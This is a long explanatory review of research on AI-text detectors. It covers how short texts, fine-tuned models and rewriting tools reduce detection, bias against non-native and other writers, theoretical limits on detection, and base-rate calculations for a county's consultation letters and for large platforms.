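In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), cutting texts to 50 words affected detectors very differently. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, while its false positive rate stayed at 1%. RADAR, a trained classifier, seemed to improve, with its detection rate rising from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. Binoculars remained stable, which is hard to reconcile with Janga and Zhan's results. The two teams used different AI models, and Shill and Nandi found that the choice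 of model affected most detectors more than any later change to the text.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the AI texts that the detector missed were most often 14 words long, and the human texts that it wrongly flagged were most often 34 words long. The study suggests a minimum length for texts that operators submit to a detector.

Commercial detectors handle short text better, as Jabarian and Imas showed with passages of under 50 words. But those passages came from plain requests to well-known models, and a campaign can make its posts harder to recognise as AI-written.

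### Posts that imitate real users

In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko of Canada's National Research Council took the role of a reasonably sophisticated campaign operator who wants posts to look natural but makes no special effort to defeat detectors. They generated 505,159 AI posts on 11 disputed topics, including abortion, Brexit, climate change and the war in Ukraine, and compared them with 11,000 tweets that people wrote before March 2022.

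The posts came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two of Meta's Llama models. The researchers used each model as its maker supplied it, and also fine-tuned it, which means training it further, on ordinary tweets. In the most realistic condition, a model received a topic and a stance and wrote a tweet expressing them. Half of the posts in each test of the detectors were human, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's posts and human tweets that each detector, or a group of human readers, classified correctly:

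| | Plain GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, default threshold | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Classifier trained on that model's own posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

GPTZero recognised the plain model's tweets almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the fine-tuned model's. The same happened with the other three models. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show which kind of mistake a detector made. If GPTZero labelled nearly every post human, it would have wrongly flagged almost no human posts but missed almost all the AI-written ones.

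The plain models' tweets had been recognizable by their style. They were longer than human tweets, contained far more emojis and rarely mentioned other users. Fine-tuning removed most of these differences and cost at most 26 dollars per model, which would not deter a serious campaign.

The classifier's 71.6% is close to a best case, because the researchers trained it on posts from the very model it had to detect. A platform would not normally have labelled posts from a campaign's private model. When the researchers trained the classifier on plain GPT-4o's posts instead, its accuracy on the fine-tuned version was 50.5%. Training on posts from a similar model, a GPT-4o fine-tuned on fewer tweets, worked better and gave 69.4%. For one of the Llama models, the same kind of substitution reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 78.2%. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that closely related models are not a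 workable substitute, though for GPT-4o accuracy started lower and fell by only 2.2 points.

The 250 human readers could barely tell the fine-tuned model's tweets from real ones, so a moderator who rereads a flagged post is unlikely to correct the detector's mistakes.

GPTZero was also less accurate, at 62%, when plain GPT-4o wrote variations on a real tweet. GPTZero missed Epoch AI's imitations much less often, but they were far longer, and Epoch AI used a much later version of the detector. Dawkins and colleagues tested models from 2024, and GPTZero has changed since, so a platform would not get exactly the same figures today.

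A newer test used posts that imitate particular people. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages. Two open models received a description of each user based on earlier messages, and wrote a reply at the point in a discussion where the user had replied. In half of the cases, the model also received the user's responses in similar discussions. The AI messages averaged 136 characters.

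Five existing detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.70 on these messages, where 0.5 is chance. They did worst on the shortest ones. Binoculars scored 0.62 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.78 on those above 150. It was also much worse at recognising the larger model's messages than the smaller model's. The best of the classifiers trained on the study's own data reached 0.97.

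To see whether this success would carry over to real bots, they tested detectors on posts by Twitter accounts that had accidentally revealed they were AI. The new classifiers scored at most 0.72 on single posts, compared with 0.62 for the best existing detector. All the detectors did better when the researchers averaged the scores of an account's posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that even 0.72 may be too optimistic, because the bots used older AI and were careless enough to expose themselves. The team tested no commercial detectors, so it is unclear how well the current versions of Pangram and GPTZero would handle such posts.

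### Rewritten text

An operator can also have software reword AI text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a model that rewords whole paragraphs while largely preserving their meaning. On 300-token texts by GPT-2, it reduced DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found that repeated rewording reduced a RoBERTa detector's detection rate from 100% to 60%. Human raters thought that 89% of the reworded passages were well written and that 70% preserved the content well.

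Those results concern early detectors. Three years later, Shill and Nandi used Krishna and colleagues' software to reword texts by 11 AI models and tested nine openly available detectors. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, Binoculars detected 74% of the original AI texts and 68% of the reworded ones. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 69% to 59%. Plain rewording no longer hides most AI text from the better statistical detectors. Software built to evade detection remains a greater threat. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that plain paraphrasing can make text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag, whereas paraphrasing guided by a detector evades even robust detectors.

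Shill and Nandi's main point is that earlier tests altered only the AI texts and compared them with untouched human writing. People also use software to reword their own writing, and the software leaves traces whether a person or an AI wrote the original. When the researchers reworded the human texts as well, Binoculars flagged 14% of them as AI-written and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, at thresholds that had flagged only 1% of the originals.

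Rewording only the AI texts in a test can make a detector look better than it is. Binoculars' AUROC seemed to rise from 0.85 to 0.93 when Shill and Nandi did this, but it fell to 0.81 when they reworded the human texts too.

Invisible formatting characters caused even more false positives, with the simple log-likelihood detector flagging 98% of the human texts that contained them. The researchers eliminated this effect by removing the characters before scoring, so an operator should clean every text first. Cleaning could not reverse replacements of individual words made by software, and Binoculars detected only 30% of the AI texts altered this way.

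It also matters whose text the software rewrites. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started from 1,800 human texts and made three AI versions of each. A model wrote one version from scratch, rewrote the human text for another, and rewrote its own version for the third. At a false positive rate of 1%, the two best detectors flagged the following shares:

| | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---:|---:|
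| AI text | 91% | 94% |
| AI text rewritten by the same AI | 78% | 83% |
| Human text rewritten by AI | 31% | 15% |

Binoculars' 15% is close to the 14% that Shill and Nandi found with different texts and software. Perrone and Romano regard the low figures for rewritten human text as a weakness, since an AI chose much of the wording. The county might welcome them, since fewer residents would be flagged for having a chatbot polish their own letters. But 15% is still many times the 1% that the county would expect from its threshold. The low figures would also help a campaign that had a model rework real people's letters.

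Commercial rewriting tools, often called humanizers, are sold as a way to make AI text pass as human. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2025) put 201 AI texts through one of these tools and measured detectors' F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate. The F1 of the detector Binoculars fell from 0.75 to 0.55, and that of a RoBERTa classifier the researchers had trained fell from 0.76 to 0.66. The sample was small, and neither detector is among today's best.

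*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested stronger detectors. After a commercial tool rewrote texts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram's average score fell to between 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to a confident verdict of "human". The correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores also dropped, from 0.74 to 0.19. A second detector would therefore be a poor check on the first if the county suspected that someone had rewritten its letters.

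### Retraining against known tools

Detector makers reply that they can train on the output of rewriting tools. *Humanized but Still True?* describes one such effort, the DAMAGE study, whose researchers evaluated 19 tools and then trained a detector to withstand them. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram missed very few rewritten passages, which suggests that a detector can resist a rewriting tool.

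But Pangram's near-zero scores in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* show that this resistance doesn't extend to every rewriting tool. A detector maker can train only on output it has collected, while the maker of a rewriting tool can test each new version against current detectors and release it when it passes.

Training can improve social media detectors on only a narrow range of text. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested two detectors that other researchers had trained on AI posts. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.999 on text similar to their training data, but 0.58 and 0.62 on posts by real Twitter bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues' own classifiers reached 0.72 after training on more realistic imitations. Better training data therefore helps, but most of the improvement disappeared outside the laboratory.

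RADAR is a more direct test because its developers trained it against paraphrasing software. In Shill and Nandi's experiment, rewording reduced its detection rate only from 24% to 21%, but it missed most AI text even before the rewording. In Perrone and Romano's experiment, it detected 67% of AI text but flagged only 12% of human text that an AI had rewritten.

Retraining can also create false positives. If a detector learns to treat the traces of a popular rewriting tool as evidence of AI authorship, it may flag residents who used the tool on their own writing. Makers who claim to catch rewritten text should therefore report, for each tool, the share of rewritten AI texts the detector catches and the share of rewritten human texts it flags. The county could measure both by running some of its old letters, and some AI letters, through common writing software. It should repeat the test on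 short comments if it plans to check those too.

Retraining a detector on text from public tools would not give it examples from a model that an operator had fine-tuned in private. Dawkins and colleagues' 71.6% result suggests that even such examples might not be enough.

### How far detection could go in theory

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will become harder as language models improve, however well a detector is trained. They proved an upper limit on any detector's AUROC. The limit depends on how much AI and human writing overlap:

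AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

TV (total variation distance) compares the probability that an AI's text falls in a given set of texts with the probability that a person's text does. It is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. TV is 0 if AI and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

In the proof, the texts a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. A plot of the highest possible detection rate against the false positive rate starts at TV, rises to 1 and stays there. The area under that line is the limit in the formula.

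If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate could be at most 21%. The county would wrongly flag 9 of its 900 human letters and catch no more than 21 of the 100 AI-written ones.

Nobody disputes the formula, but the pessimistic conclusion also requires that TV is small or shrinking. Researchers can't measure TV directly because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models come closer to human writing. They support this with experiments on an artificial language and on four sizes of GPT-2, with GPT-2's vocabulary reduced to five groups of tokens. In both experiments, larger models had a smaller TV. This is weak evidence about today's chatbots, whose makers train them to be helpful assistants rather than to write like a typical person.

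Detectors' own results provide better evidence of TV. The detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, so the gap between them in a large test gives an approximate lower bound on TV. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, Pangram detected every plainly prompted passage and flagged no human ones, so TV for those passages must have been close to 1. It detected 90% of the imitations, which implies a TV of about 0.9 or more. For the tweets by fine-tuned GPT-4o, the specially trained classifier's accuracy of 71.6% corresponds to a gap of 43 percentage points, so TV was probably at least 0.43. Those tweets therefore still differed from human ones in ways that GPTZero missed, and its failure was not due to a theoretical limit.

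Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that even a small difference between AI and human text becomes detectable with enough text from the same source. Suppose 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts contain some feature, and the posts are otherwise indistinguishable. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2. A detector that flags every post with the feature catches 60% of AI posts and wrongly flags 40% of human ones. A detector that flags an author when at least 13 of 25 independent posts contain the feature catches 85% of AI authors and wrongly flags 15% of human ones. If it requires a majority of 101 posts, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

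The number of samples needed generally grows in proportion to 1 ÷ TV², so halving TV quadruples it. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs, with AI versions by GPT-2. When a simple classifier judged two texts from the same source together instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. A longer text helps for the same reason as additional texts, according to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023). This fits the poor results on ten-token passages.

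The calculation with 101 posts assumes that each post provides independent evidence. Posts by one author often resemble each other, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that a detector then needs more samples. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, add that some passages in AI text, such as "Thank you for your letter", could equally have been written by people and so provide no evidence of AI authorship. If sentences are independent and a share α of them are human-like, the amount of text needed grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − α)². A detector needs about twice as much text when 30% of sentences are human-like, and four times as much when 50% are. Formal letters to a council are full of stock phrases, so they may offer less evidence than their length suggests.

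Krishna and colleagues separately object that the limit doesn't apply when an AI provider searches its own stored outputs for a match.

Chakraborty and colleagues' reply is strongest when a platform has hundreds of posts from one suspicious account. It helps much less with a single essay or a one-off comment. The operator who sends the county 400 letters about the solar farm supplies plenty of text, but under 400 names, so the county would have to work out which letters belong together before it could combine the evidence.

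## Checking which human writers are wrongly flagged

A detector can have a low false positive rate across all residents but a high one for a particular group. Suppose 50 of the county's 900 human-written letters come from people who learned English as adults. If the detector flags 10 of those letters and none of the others, its overall false positive rate is about 1%, but the rate for that group is 20%.

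### The 2023 study of non-native writers

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on two sets of human-written essays: 91 TOEFL practice essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL is an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

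People writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar sentence patterns. A language model can predict these easily, so the text has low perplexity. Many detectors of the time used low perplexity as a sign that AI wrote the text. The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

To test this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's. The average false positive rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their rate rose from 5% to 57%. Word choice therefore had a large effect on the verdicts. But this also means the detectors were less likely to flag the TOEFL essays after an AI had reworked them, even though the essays were no longer purely human.

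Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a much older model. The two groups of writers also differed in age and writing task, so first language may not explain the whole gap.

### Whether current detectors have the same bias

The best evidence that a detector can avoid this bias comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. The researchers ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, it flagged almost no essays. They found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. The essays were 250 to 500 words long, and the researchers counted only high-confidence "AI" verdicts. GPTZero gave them free access to its software.

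Another commercial detector, Plagramme, did worse on the original essays. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran it on the texts from the 2023 study, and it flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones. That is much lower than 61%, but a county could hardly accept it. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with how predictable the essays were, so low perplexity doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap between the two groups.

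*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, carried out for the company Pindrop, of 16 freely available detectors. The test used 41,743 essays by American school students, 10,664 of whom were still learning English. Most of the detectors gave learners' essays higher AI scores, usually by a small margin. The largest gap, 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, came from a detector that had done slightly worse than chance at recognising AI text. More accurate detectors generally showed less bias, and Desklib, the most accurate, scored the two groups within 0.001 of each other.

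Seven of the detectors were significantly more likely to flag English learners who were not White, while only one did so for White learners. But the data contained 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, so a gap of the same size is harder to confirm in the White group.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that the bias is built into detection. It suggests that trained classifiers may pick up on how typical a text is, which is also what statistical detectors measure. If typical wording also distinguishes the disadvantaged writers, neither retraining the detector nor correcting its scores text by text will remove the bias. The admissions data count against the strongest form of this argument, because a detector that flags almost no human essays can produce only a small gap between groups, whatever it measures.

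The bias therefore depends on the detector, and good results for one commercial product are weak evidence about another. Jabarian and Imas found low false positive rates for Pangram, but their test had no separate group of non-native writers, so it can't show whether Pangram wrongly flags them more often.

Even help from a human editor can change a verdict. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used documents by non-native writers and the versions that professional editors had corrected. On 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, 13 freely available detectors responded as differently as these five:

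| | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Simple log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The researchers converted every detector's scores to a common scale and used one fixed threshold, so the rates near 100% may reflect a badly placed threshold more than the writing itself. The changes after editing are more informative. If a resident asked a friend to correct her letter, MAGE would become less likely to flag it and Fast-DetectGPT would become more likely to. The study had no native writers for comparison, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

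### Languages other than English

In Czech, Al Ali and colleagues found the reverse of the effect that Liang and colleagues reported. They compared 450 essays by foreign students of Czech with 450 by native schoolchildren, and the foreign students' essays were less predictable. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but misspellings and wrong word endings make it less so, and Czech has many endings that learners can get wrong. Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 essays by foreign students and 1 of 100 by native children. It flagged none of the 29 essays by the most advanced foreign students, but with so few essays, the true rate could still be as high as 10%.

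Most available detectors don't work for Kazakh. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five popular free detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT. One flagged 81% of them as AI-written. Desklib, which had shown little bias against English learners in American schools, flagged 59% of the Kazakh passages and 80% of the student reports and essays among them. Raising the thresholds didn't help, because at a false positive rate of about 1%, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the AI text.

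Ozaman also trained classifiers on Kazakh text. One of them wrongly flagged 76 of every 1,000 human passages at its default threshold. Resetting the threshold with 391 other human passages reduced this to 8. The classifier still caught 99% of text from the AI models whose output it had trained on, but only 47% of text from KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan.

These rates describe Kazakh web text, which is not always clean human writing. Ozaman, a native speaker, read a sample of 52 passages labeled human and found only 33 of them sound. Five read like machine translation. GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram did not list Kazakh among their supported languages in October 2026, so the county would have no good reason to run any letters it received in Kazakh through them.

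### Formal writing, templates and length limits

Native speakers also write predictably when the genre requires it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that literature reviews are prone to false positives, probably because they are formulaic, and cites false positive rates of up to 8% for some types of medical journal. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that human answers full of medical terms resembled AI text on its measure. In the Czech study, a simple word-counting classifier flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, while Plagramme flagged 4%.

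A consultation can itself cause this problem. If the county's form asks residents to state their interest in the site, list their grounds for objecting and stay under 150 words, their answers will resemble one another. Kirichenko (2026) argues in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* that strict instructions, editorial rules and website templates make human writing more like what people expect from a machine.

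The study tested part of this argument on 1,882 Russian documents. Four AI models wrote texts for 45 tasks, each with three versions of the instructions. Each comparison was between two texts by the same model, so any change in score had to come from the instructions. Of the four scores used, three went down and one went up. Removing emphasis markers also changed a confident "machine" verdict to "human". The words stayed the same, but the software treated different lines as headings.

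The main comparison used only AI text, so it doesn't show how many people a detector would flag because of a template. But it is another reason to doubt comparisons between groups given different writing tasks, such as the TOEFL candidates and the American pupils.

Length limits can cause false positives in a trained classifier if the AI texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones. This happened in the Kazakh study. At its default threshold, the classifier flagged 7.6% of full human passages, but 24.4% when Ozaman cut them to 50 words. It was also more likely to flag a human passage with no digits, because most of the human training texts had some and most of the AI texts had none. A resident who writes a short letter about the view from her window, with no dates or measurements, could be flagged for both reasons.

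### Claims about neurodivergent writers

Some autistic writers have reported that people or software mistook their work for AI text. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, looked for this pattern in about 60,000 Reddit posts. OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums about autism and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When the researchers compared only the first 300 words of longer posts, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. This difference is statistically significant but amounts to about five extra flags per 1,000 posts.

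This is weak evidence about the detectors a platform would use today, because the RoBERTa detector is out of date. The researchers also inferred who was autistic from the forum they posted in, which probably put some people in the wrong group and made the gap look smaller than it is. But the forums discuss different subjects, and that alone could produce a gap. Posts from the autism forums did not have lower perplexity, so the explanation for why non-native writers are flagged doesn't seem to apply.

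*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four free detectors on essays by students with and without a disability. The gaps between the two groups were small for two detectors and larger for the other two. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper describes evaluating only human texts but reports measures that normally require AI texts as well. "Disability" also covers much more than autism. Neither study tested a commercial detector or writers with a confirmed diagnosis, so it is plausible but unproven that current detectors disadvantage neurodivergent people.

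### Correct flags on honest writers

A correct flag can also harm an honest resident, such as one who has a chatbot translate or polish her own objection. Lowering the false positive rate doesn't protect her, because the flag is not a false positive.

In the admissions study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones in 2025. It had flagged virtually nobody in either group before ChatGPT, so the gap most likely reflects how much each group used AI. The programme had forbidden AI, so applicants who used it had broken a rule. In a consultation without such a rule, a county that discarded flagged letters could exclude non-native residents at nearly twice the rate of others, even if the detector never misjudged who wrote a text.

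Human readers can do similar harm without a detector. The programme didn't screen essays with software, yet each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points. In a separate experiment, admissions officers rated essays lower when they believed AI had written them, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict limit on false positives would let people use AI for light help with little risk of being flagged. The Kazakh results only partly support this. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the classifier flagged 7.7% of human passages that an AI had polished and 7.9% of passages that software had translated from Russian. Most of these passages were not flagged, but they were about ten times as likely to be flagged as passages people wrote without help.

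Liang and colleagues observed in 2023 that non-native writers might have to use AI to avoid being wrongly flagged as AI. Doing so now could get their text correctly flagged, because GPTZero's "AI" verdict is meant to include human text that an AI has rewritten.

### A local test for each group

When the county tests a detector on its old letters, it should include enough from each group the detector might wrongly flag, such as people who learned English as adults and people who answer through the standard form. Some old letters may contain machine translation. If a group left few letters, the county could pay volunteers to write new ones under supervision. Volunteers should state their own first language, because guessing it from a surname is unreliable. Letters from different groups should also match in subject and length, so that differences between tasks aren't mistaken for differences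 between groups.

The cap on the false positive rate, say 1%, should apply to each group separately. The county uses half of the letters to find the lowest threshold that keeps every group under the cap. It then has to use that threshold for everyone, because it won't know each new sender's background. The group that the detector wrongly flags most often therefore determines how much AI text the county will miss, and if that is too much, the detector is unsuitable.

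The county must then check the threshold on the other half. Ozaman calculated that a threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of 391 passages could have a true error rate between 0.4% and 2.6%.

The number of letters needed for this check follows from a short calculation. If a detector's true false positive rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent letters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the county needs a sample so large that a detector with a rate of exactly 1% would have at most a 5% chance of flagging nothing:

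0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 = 298.1

The county therefore needs 299 letters from each group, and the detector must not flag any of them. This is a harsh test. A detector with a true rate of only 0.2% would fail it almost half the time. Larger samples allow a few mistakes at the same level of confidence:

| False flags allowed | Letters needed per group | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
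|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The detector has to pass in every group. This good detector has an 87% chance of passing in any one group of 628 letters, so its chance of passing in all four groups is about 57% (0.87⁴). A cap of 0.5% would require at least 598 letters per group, and with only 598, a single false flag would fail the detector. Each letter should come from a different person, because several letters by one author provide less independent evidence.

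Few counties will have that many letters from a small community. If the detector flags none of 60 letters, the county can be 95% confident only that the group's false positive rate is below about 5%. The county should publish that limit rather than call the detector fair. Most published tests have the same limitation, and even flagging none of the 91 TOEFL essays would not have verified a 1% cap.

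If the county also tests letters that residents wrote themselves and then had an AI translate or polish, it should report how often those letters are flagged in each group, separately from the false positives.

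## Calculating how many flags are right on a large platform

With a false positive rate of 1%, the county would wrongly flag about nine of its 900 human-written letters. A large platform using the same detector could wrongly flag a million posts a day. Campaign posts are also likely to be a much smaller share of its traffic, so a smaller proportion of its flags would be right.

Suppose the platform receives 100 million posts a day, and 100,000 of them are AI-written posts from covert campaigns, a base rate of 0.1%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many campaign posts a real platform carries. To begin with, suppose people wrote all the other posts without AI.

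### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule, a theorem for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, turns a detector's error rates into its precision. Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*. Correct flags then make up *b* × *d* of all posts, and wrong flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. This gives the formula:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

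Suppose a platform has 100 million posts, of which a campaign wrote 100,000 and people wrote the rest. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90,000 campaign posts and 999,000 human ones. The share of flags that are right is 90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 999,000), or 8.3%, so about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong.

Catching more of the campaign posts would barely help. Even a detection rate of 100% would raise precision only to 9.1%. A lower false positive rate makes far more difference:

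| False positive rate | Campaign posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 90,000 | 999,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90,000 | 9,990 | 90% |

This detector's flags are right more often than wrong only if its false positive rate is below about 0.09%, which is roughly the base rate multiplied by the detection rate.

The platform might raise precision by flagging a post only when two detectors agree. If their errors are independent, two detectors with false positive rates of 1% will both flag only 0.01% of human posts. Requiring agreement also lowers the share of campaign posts caught to 81%, but it raises precision to 89%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested for independence using Binoculars and a free, open version of Pangram. On 1.77 million English web pages from before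 2022, both detectors flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. So a second detector of a different kind can remove many false positives.

### When most AI text is harmless

On a real platform, many people use chatbots for ordinary reasons, such as translating a comment or tidying up an advertisement. Suppose 20 million of the daily posts are AI-written but harmless, which leaves 79.9 million human ones. The detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.01% false positive rate now produces these flags:

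| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI-written, from covert campaigns | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| AI-written, harmless | 20,000,000 | 18,000,000 |
| Human-written | 79,900,000 | 7,990 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 18,097,990 |

AI wrote 99.96% of the posts the detector flags, but only about 0.5% of the flagged posts come from a campaign.

Even a perfect detector wouldn't solve this. It would flag all 100,000 campaign posts, all 20 million harmless AI posts and no human ones, so campaign posts would still make up only 0.5% of the flags, the same as their share of all AI-written posts. Knowing that an AI wrote a post raises the chance that it belongs to a campaign from 0.1% to 0.5%, and better accuracy can't raise it further without other information about the post.

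In practice, campaign posts could make up an even smaller share of the flags, because campaign operators try to avoid detection and most other users don't. If imitating real users halved the detection rate for campaign posts to 45%, those posts would make up only 0.25% of the flags. Raising the threshold could reduce the share further, since disguised posts would probably be among the first to drop below it.

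A detector that ignored light AI help would flag less harmless text, but current products don't reliably ignore it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of academic abstracts that an AI had only refined, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%.

Public offices already receive a lot of AI text from ordinary people. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's reporting, quotes a senior Labour Party caseworker who says AI had some part in half the emails she and her colleagues receive. She says they received few such emails in 2024 and now receive a huge number. An office that treated every AI-written email as part of a campaign would misjudge a large share of the people who write to it.

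### What a test without mistakes can prove

The false positive rate of 0.01% was an assumption, and a platform would need a very large test to confirm it. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages. The method used for the county's letters gives the highest false positive rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/495) = 0.6%

A detector with that rate would wrongly flag about 480,000 of the platform's 79.9 million human posts every day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero.

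When a test finds no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of texts gives a good approximation of this limit. The table shows how slowly it falls:

| Human texts tested, none flagged | Highest compatible false positive rate | Wrong flags a day at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 2.4 million |
| 495 | 0.6% | 480,000 |
| 1,992 | 0.15% | 120,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8,000 |

Only 100 of Jabarian and Imas's 1,992 human passages were restaurant reviews, so even a perfect result on those would be weak evidence of how a detector treats short, informal posts.

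In a much larger test, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. That is a rate of 0.01%, with an upper limit of about 0.03%, or 25,000 wrong flags a day on the platform. This is good evidence that a detector can achieve a false positive rate near 0.01% on web pages. But the researchers left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, and many social media posts are shorter than that.

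These limits account only for chance, not for differences between a platform's posts and the test texts, which can matter more. Visokay and colleagues set the open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in a standard test collection. It then flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. At a rate of 4.5%, the platform would wrongly flag 3.6 million posts a day.

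### How much online text AI writes

The example assumed that about a fifth of the platform's posts are AI-written. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a forecast in a 2022 Europol report that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are well below that and vary widely with the kind of text.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for detector errors. The share was about 30% on .com sites and 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

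*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 33% for English pages a month later, although both teams used Common Crawl and the open version of Pangram. The difference probably comes from their methods. Visokay and colleagues excluded very short pages, corrected for AI text that the detector had missed and used a setting that flagged more pages. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of flagged pages without a correction.

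New pages contain much more AI text than old ones. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, averaged the results of three detectors and found that about half of new online articles were written mainly by AI. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), this figure covers news articles, blog posts and listicles, and has barely changed for more than a year.

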